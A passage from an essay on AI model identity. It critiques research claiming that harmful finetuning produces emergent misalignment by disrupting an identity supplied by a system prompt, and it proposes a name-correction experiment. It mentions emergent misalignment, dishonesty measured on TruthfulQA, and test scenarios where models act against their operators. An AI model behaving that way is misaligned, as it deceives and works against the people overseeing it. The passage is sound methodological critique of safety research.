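They conclude that harmful training works by disrupting a coherent character, which the prompt helps to supply. But in the main comparison, the prompt was also present during testing, so the model may have learned to misbehave when it saw that text, regardless of the identity it described.

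Readers raised this objection to an earlier post from the same project, *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*. One asked for comparisons with a prompt of similar length that didn't mention identity and one that gave the model a different name. The researchers had not run these comparisons, and replied that the wording was probably unimportant as long as the prompt matched the one used in post-training. That reply weakens the case that identity is what matters. Another reader had trained the same Qwen model with an empty system prompt and still got emergent misalignment.

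Readers also questioned the post's main measure, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can score badly on it through ignorance or incoherence as well as dishonesty. The later paper addressed much of this criticism by adding three other measures, including two scenarios in which the model could act against its operators. It did not add the missing prompt comparisons.

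This uncertainty gives Harbor Lab a reason to test Tessel with and without its identity line after every round of training, because damage tied to the line might appear only when the line is present.

### The experiment nobody has published

Nobody appears to have corrected a model's false name, trained the model on something else and then asked it again. The July experiments came closest. They retrained assistants whose developers had presumably taught them their names, but it is not known whether those names had replaced false ones.

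A researcher could take a model that reliably gives the wrong name and correct three copies of it, one by fine-tuning, one with synthetic documents and one by editing its weights directly. The researcher would then train these copies and an uncorrected one on the same coding data. At several points during training, the researcher would ask each copy direct and indirect questions in several languages, with and without a system prompt, and count how often it gave the new name, the old name or some other name.
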